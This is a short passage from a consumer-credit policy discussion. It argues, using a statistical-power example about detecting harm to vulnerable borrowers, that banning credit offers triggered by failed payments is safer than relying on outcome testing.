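An outcome duty also works only as well as firms can measure outcomes. Suppose a lender has 100,000 customers, 2% of whom are especially vulnerable, and splits them evenly between two groups. With 1,000 vulnerable customers in each group, it could reliably detect an increase in their rate of harm only if the rate rose from 1.0% to about 2.7%. For a lender of that size, banning credit offers triggered by a failed payment is safer than relying on a test that could miss a doubling of that rate.
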